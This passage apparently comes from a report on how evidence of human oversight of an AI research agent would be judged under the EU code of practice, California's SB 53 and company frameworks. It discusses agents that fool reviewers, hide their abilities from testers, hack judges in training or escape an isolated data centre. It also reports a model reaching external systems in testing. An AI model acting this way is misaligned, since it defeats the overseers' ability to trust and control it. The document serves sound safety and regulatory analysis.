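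Measurements of the agent's internal activity are more independent, because they do not require anyone to assess its work. But interpreting them usually requires examples of known honesty and dishonesty, so researchers still have to assume that what holds for the cases they can check also holds for the rest. Dung and Mai add that training a model on such measurements may teach it to deceive more effectively. Tests of whether the agent is able to sabotage research have a different weakness, because an agent that wanted to fool its reviewers might also hide its abilities from testers.

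Evidence about the offline data centre is probably the most independent. Whether the agent can reach the internet depends on cables, hardware and access rules, and engineers can check these without judging any research. However, this evidence only addresses escape, and false results can still get out in papers that the reviewers have approved.

For detecting false results, the best second line of evidence is probably to have engineers rebuild the important experiments from their written descriptions alone. A flaw hidden in the code would not carry over to the new version, however persuasive the agent had been. Both lines of evidence could still fail if the experiment was designed to answer the wrong question, so the company would need someone else to check the design.

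This second leg need not be very strong. Suppose the company is only 60 per cent confident that rebuilding would catch any flaw that mattered, and its doubts are independent of those about oversight. Combining this with the 59 per cent from the oversight chain gives 84 per cent confidence. Adding a second oversight experiment as good as the first would give 70 per cent.

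## What regulators and company frameworks ask of such evidence

A company that has combined its reviewers' trial with rebuilt experiments may have to present both to a regulator. The European Union's code of practice would require it to justify its belief that the remaining risk is acceptable, while California's law would mainly require it to describe how it manages risk. Neither text sets a minimum number of test cases, a confidence level or a maximum error rate for a judge.

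### The European code and its enforcement

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

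The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and lists independent external evaluations and monitoring after release among their subjects. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

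### Three places for an oversight result

Signatories to the code send the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out a model's risks, the tests used to assess them and the safeguards. The code's examples of suitable tests include question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. They do not include sandwiching, weak-to-strong training or debate, but the list is not exhaustive, so a report could still include an oversight result.

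If a company cites someone else's experiment, the result counts as model-independent information under the code. Signatories gather this information through methods such as literature reviews and use it to design their own evaluations. A published debate experiment would therefore give the reviewer's company a good reason to test a critic, but the company would still have to run the test on its own model.

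An oversight result can also be evidence about how a model tends to behave. Every signatory to the code must assess four risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment with human intent and the ability to evade human oversight among the possible sources of such risks.

The company can instead present oversight as a safeguard. The code's examples of safeguards include fine-tuning for safety, which would cover debate training, and monitoring, which would cover a judge that checks outputs during use. The evaluations must then show how well the safeguard works, in greater depth if the company relies on it more. The company must also describe in its Model Report any use of the model to oversee or evaluate other models, so it would have to disclose that its critic was a copy of the agent.

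The third route is probably the most natural because of how the code treats acceptable risk. For loss of control, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, and may add its tendencies and other measures. A weak model can stay in a low tier because it cannot do much harm. Evidence about oversight becomes important once a model reaches a tier for which the company has promised safeguards.

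### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

The code requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and its glossary, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines all three.

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and it has no methodological flaws that could undermine them. A company may show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, controls for confounding, and repeated runs under varied conditions. The glossary also lists keeping test data out of training and blinding human annotators. The reviewers' trial would do reasonably well on sample size, but less well on blinding if the reviewers knew that the agent had submitted every program as finished work.

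External validity means that a company can use test results as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it differs from real use. This requirement is modest, because a company could document that engineers planted the flaws in its trial without knowing whether this matters. To support a safety claim, it would also have to estimate how much the miss rate changes in real use.

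Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Independent researchers might repeat the evaluation, or the company might securely share its data and code with the AI Office. Repeating the evaluation is easier with a model judge, whose version and instructions the company can preserve, than with human reviewers who have already seen the programs.

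The glossary gives all these ways of showing rigour as examples, introduced with "may". A company could call its sample large enough without stating the error rate it was trying to rule out, even though that rate determines how large the sample has to be.

The code also requires safeguards to be robust under "adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Both are attacks on a finished model. Judge hacking arises during the developer's own training, so a company could test against every listed attack without learning what happens when it trains an agent on its reviewers' verdicts. The code as a whole still seems to cover the problem, because signatories must take into account how far their safeguards have been circumvented or subverted and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A regulator could reasonably use that wording to ask for a training test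 like DeepMind's.

### Safety margins and reasons for proceeding

Signatories to the code must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the assessment, the safeguards and the model, which may become more capable after it is assessed. The code leaves the size of the margin to each company.

Suppose the reviewer's company decides that its reviewers may miss at most 10 per cent of flawed programs. They missed 4.8 per cent in the trial, which is 5.2 points below the limit, but the upper bound on their miss rate was 7.8 per cent. Sampling error alone could therefore take up three of those points, leaving 2.2 to cover every difference between the trial and the deployment. If the true miss rate on planted flaws were 7.8 per cent, catching the agent's own flaws 3 per cent less often than planted ones would put the reviewers over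 the limit.

The code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties. No record of that accuracy exists for oversight of systems more capable than their judges, which is a reason for a wider margin.

The Model Report must then justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins, and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A well-written justification would come close to a safety case, although the chapter never uses that term. The conditions would work much like defeaters written down in advance. A signatory would also have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, an explanation reviewers found missing from DeepMind's scheming case.

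For an agent in training, the conditions need to be specific. The company might write that its justification lapses after 200 more rounds of training on the reviewers' verdicts, or as soon as a copy of the agent that has been trained further begins to fool the reviewers. The code lists further training after the initial run among the changes that can require a new report. The company must finish the new assessment before it makes the changed model available on the market. A company that retrains its agent every few days, as in the safety case sketch based on debate, would have to either write a justification that covers a range of future versions or update its report constantly.

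### What the AI Office could check

Signatories must give the Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a risk, and explain how they ran and scored each test. This should discourage a company from trying twenty protocols and reporting only the best.

They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples can show what the tasks looked like, but they are too few to test an error rate well. In the DeepMind debate experiment, 25.3 per cent of the final answers were wrong, but a random sample of five would contain no wrong answers 23 per cent of the time. The Office can ask for a larger sample, and it should do so when the evidence is meant to support a claim about errors.

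Independent evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on who should qualify. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If an engineer needs two weeks to establish whether one research program is sound, checking fifty programs in 20 business days would take 25 engineers. Outside evaluators are therefore more likely to check how the company obtained its answer key than to build their own.

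The Office may learn more after release. It told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that analysis of how people actually use a model can feed into the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. For the reviewers, this could include checking old verdicts once later experiments have shown which results were wrong.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this kind of access leaves out the choices companies make about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She objects that nobody compels companies to disclose these as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them.

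Her criticism seems a little too strong for companies that have signed the code. They have to describe how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessment, and the Office can request that record. But the code does not specifically require a company to record why it stopped at 250 programs, or why it compared debate with one baseline instead of another. The public will see even less, because companies publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

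### California asks for a description

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In an analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, which the governor had vetoed, and noted that it relies on transparency to hold developers accountable.

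The main document under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* is a framework that a large developer publishes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it describes, among other things, how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, governs this work, and assesses risks from using its models internally. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

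A company required to describe its approach could comply by writing that trained reviewers, assisted by a critic model, check its agent's research code. It would not have to argue that those reviewers catch enough of the flaws.

According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promises to measure its reviewers' miss rate before each deployment and keep the upper bound below 10 per cent, the developer is legally required to do so. A vague framework creates only a vague obligation, so the standard of evidence is largely up to the developer.

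| Document | What the developer provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | A justification for accepting the risks, with test results and the conditions under which it lapses | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| SB 53 framework | A description of how the developer manages catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 transparency report | Details of a new or substantially modified model before deployment | The public |
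| SB 53 summary on internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The last document is the most relevant to the reviewer's agent, which works only inside the company. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. An oversight result might therefore contribute to a filing that no independent researcher reads.

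### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but frameworks now also have a legal role. Under the European code, a company uses its framework to set the criteria for judging whether its own risks are acceptable.

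In May 2026 OpenAI announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the California law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework applies to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight mechanisms. That concern is close to the one about the reviewer's agent, so evidence on how often reviewers can be fooled would clearly be relevant.

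Companies also change their frameworks, sometimes soon after an incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI admitted its safety rules were outdated and began to rewrite them, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. A filing should therefore name the version of the framework it relies on. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the company set its acceptance criterion before or after seeing the test results.

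### Rewriting "45 per cent of the gap"

Suppose a developer's draft filing contains the sentence "debate training recovered 45% of the performance gap". The sentence is an accurate report of the result from Kenton and colleagues, but it gives a reviewer at the AI Office neither an error rate nor the conclusion that the developer wants to draw. A version fit for a filing might read:

> Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the votes of a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge as the reward. After training in which a critic argued against each solution in at most 150 words, 25.3% of the model's final answers to held-out problems were wrong. The error rate was 27.4% after training with the same judge but no critic, and 22.7% after one training run on the true answers. The critic reduced errors by 2.1 percentage points (approximate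 95% interval 0.7 to 3.5, probably too narrow). The first two error rates come from the most accurate point in training, which the researchers identified with an answer key. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer with the critic than without it. When the researchers removed the word limit, the critic learned to win by writing at length. A critique alone was much less robust with a weaker judge. The researchers did not test research code, human judges or a model that had already learned to misbehave. We cite this result to support the claim that a length-limited critic can slow the decline of a judge's accuracy during training of this kind, not as evidence of our own system's error rate.

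The interval is a rough calculation from the lower ends of the published intervals, assuming that those intervals are symmetrical and the two results are independent. A real filing should use an interval calculated from the answers to each problem. The new version leaves out the 45 per cent because the three error rates make it unnecessary.

Each part of the statement gives a reviewer something to ask for:

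| Part of the statement | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| System and judge | Exact model versions, instructions and number of votes |
| Tasks | The problems themselves, and whether any of them appeared in training data |
| Baseline | Whether the run without a critic got as much tuning as the run with one |
| Absolute error | A random sample of answers, scored again |
| Interval | Results for each problem, and how much they vary when training is repeated |
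| Optimisation pressure | Accuracy throughout training, including after the peak |
| Known defeaters | The runs without a word limit and with the weaker judge |
| Claim | Whether the filing relies on the result for anything broader |

Another company could send the AI Office this statement only as background. To justify using its own agent, the reviewer's company would need a statement about its own trial, which might read:

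> Engineers planted flaws in 250 programs like those our agent writes. Our reviewers, using version 3 of our critic, approved 12 of the programs (4.8%; upper bound 7.8% with 95% confidence, if errors are independent). A second group without the critic approved 60 of 250. We accept a miss rate of up to 10%. Flaws written by the agent may be harder to find than planted ones, and we have not yet measured by how much. This result no longer applies if we change the critic or its instructions, or train the agent for more than 200 further rounds on the reviewers' verdicts.

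This statement is less impressive than "80 per cent fewer missed flaws", which would also be accurate. But a regulator could see from it that the margin is thin and that the company has not measured the difference most likely to eliminate it. The regulator could then require the company to measure that difference before the agent's results go into a safety evaluation.
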